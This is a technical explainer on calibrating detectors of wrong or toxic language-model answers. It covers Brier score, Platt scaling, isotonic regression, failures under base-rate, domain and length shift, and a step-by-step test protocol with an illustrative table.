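A detector can rank answers well without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose 10 percent of answers are wrong. A detector that gives every wrong answer a 95 percent chance of being wrong and every correct answer a 90 percent chance ranks them perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because its probabilities are all far above the actual error rate. A detector that gives every answer a 10 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank the answers at all.

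*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. In the example, the detector with perfect ranking scores 0.73 and the constant one scores 0.09. Expected calibration error is computed by sorting the predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the average prediction and the actual error rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. The constant detector gets a perfect score of zero on this measure, so expected calibration error isn't a sufficient test on its own.

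Park and colleagues studied process reward models, which score partial solutions. These scores are often read as the probability of eventual success. To measure the true probability, they had a language model finish each partial solution many times. The reward models tended to be too optimistic, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. One reason is that the probability of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and the reward model doesn't receive that information.

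Such overestimates do no harm when the score is used only to pick the best solution, but they matter when it is used to decide how much work to do. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, reaching a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about log(0.05)/log(1 − q) attempts. With a true q of 0.1, that is 29 attempts. If the reward model's estimate is 0.5, the system would stop after 5, with only a 41 percent chance of at least one success.

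### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Labelled examples can turn a score into a probability without retraining either expert. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two numbers, a and b:

P(error) = 1/(1 + e^(−(ar + b))).

Fitting chooses the values of a and b that make the labels most probable. If the experts were exact, a would be 1 and b would be log(π/(1 − π)), so comparing the fitted values with these also helps diagnose errors in the ratio. If a were 0.1, for example, 10 nats of apparent evidence would count as only 1 nat. GeDi learns a scale and bias of the same form and applies them after dividing by length.

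Platt scaling can work with a few hundred labeled answers, provided that enough of them are wrong, because it estimates only two numbers. If 1 percent of answers are wrong, 1,000 randomly chosen answers would contain only about 10 errors, too few to fit the curve reliably.

Isotonic regression requires only that the probability of error never falls as the score rises, not that it follows a particular curve. Suppose six answers, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means wrong. The third answer is wrong but the fourth is correct, which breaks the rule, so the procedure averages their labels. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

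The method usually needs a thousand labels or more. With only the six in the example, it assigns two answers a probability of error of 0 and two a probability of 1. Scores outside the range of the labelled data are also a problem, because the method typically gives them the same probability as the nearest labelled score.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression improves a poor ranking. Platt scaling leaves the order unchanged when a is positive, and isotonic regression can only create ties. If the scores contain no information about errors, the best either method can do is return the base rate for every answer.

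A single curve may also be too simple. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts only the slope, was not enough for process reward models. They retrained the last layer on measured success rates, with separate outputs for low, middle and high estimates, and this reduced the calibration error. Using the low estimate to decide how many attempts to make reduces the risk of stopping too early. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) used another method that also produces a range, based on the model's internal state. This method substantially improved calibration for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

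### When the mapping stops working

A change in the base rate is the easiest failure to repair. Suppose someone fits a Platt curve on data in which half the answers are wrong and then uses it where only 1 percent are. The curve's log-odds will be too high by log 99, or 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 from the intercept b corrects this and lowers a predicted error probability of 95 percent to 16 percent.

This correction assumes that only the proportion of right and wrong answers has changed, so it fails if the kinds of errors have changed too. For example, a newer model may make fewer mistakes because it no longer makes the obvious ones, and its remaining errors could have much lower scores than those in the calibration data.

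A change of domain can move the scores of correct answers as well. A curve with a = 0.5 and b = −1, fitted on a general forum where a typical harmless comment has r = −5, gives such a comment a 3 percent chance of being toxic. On a medical forum, words for body parts might raise r to 2 for an equally harmless comment, and the curve would then give 50 percent. Adjusting b for the new base rate would not fix this, because harmless comments now get different scores. The curve would have to be refitted on labeled comments from the medical forum.

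Length causes a similar failure. If two comments both average 0.1 nats per token, the same curve gives the one with 50 tokens a probability of 82 percent and the one with 200 tokens a probability of 99.99 percent. If the 0.1 nats reflect style, the longer comment is no more likely to be toxic. The calibration data should therefore cover the lengths that occur in use, or the mapping should take length as a second input.

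### A test protocol

No result discussed here demonstrates that a negative expert's ratio is calibrated for a target model's own answers. Testing that would take the following steps:

1. Define the error and what the probability refers to, such as a whole answer or one step. Whole answers are the easiest to label. For single tokens, the definition matters a great deal, since Lin and colleagues' critical tokens differed from the errors people marked in most cases.
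2. Generate answers with the target model, using the prompts, lengths and contrast strength of actual use. Choose a random sample so that it has the real base rate. At an error rate of 5 percent, 2,000 answers contain about 100 errors.
3. Have people label the answers without seeing the scores. Where an exact check exists, such as the known result of a calculation, use that.
4. Put some questions in a fitting set and the others in a test set. All answers to a question should go in the same set, so that the mapping can't benefit from having seen the question.
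5. Fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression on the fitting set, then apply it unchanged to the test set.
6. Repeat the test on a second domain without refitting the mapping.

If errors are very rare, the researchers can label more of the high-scoring answers and correct for it. For example, if they label every high-scoring answer but only one in ten of the others, each of the others they label should count ten times.

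A reliability diagram then plots the average predicted probability of error in each bin against the share of answers in that bin that were wrong. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. The table gives invented results for 2,000 answers.

| Average predicted chance of error | Answers | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,400 | 4% |
| 20% | 400 | 12% |
| 50% | 150 | 26% |
| 85% | 50 | 44% |

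The actual error rate rises with the prediction, so the ranking is useful. But only 44 percent of the 50 answers in the last row are wrong, while the average prediction is 85 percent. The standard error of the 44 percent is about 7 points, so chance alone can't explain the gap. The expected calibration error is only about 5 percentage points because most answers are in the first row. Anyone who acts only on high-scoring answers should look at those bins separately.

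Ranking should be reported separately, commonly as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. This area doesn't depend on the base rate, so the report should also give the share of flagged answers that are wrong. It should include the Brier score beside the reliability diagram, along with the Brier score of a constant prediction equal to the base rate.

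The last comparison is with a plain classifier trained on the same good and bad text as the two experts and calibrated on the same fitting set. It outputs a probability directly and takes one pass through one model. If it matches the ratio in both ranking and calibration, there is little reason to run two models to estimate the chance of error, though the negative expert may still be useful for steering. A second baseline that uses only the answer's length would show whether either detector has learned much beyond length.
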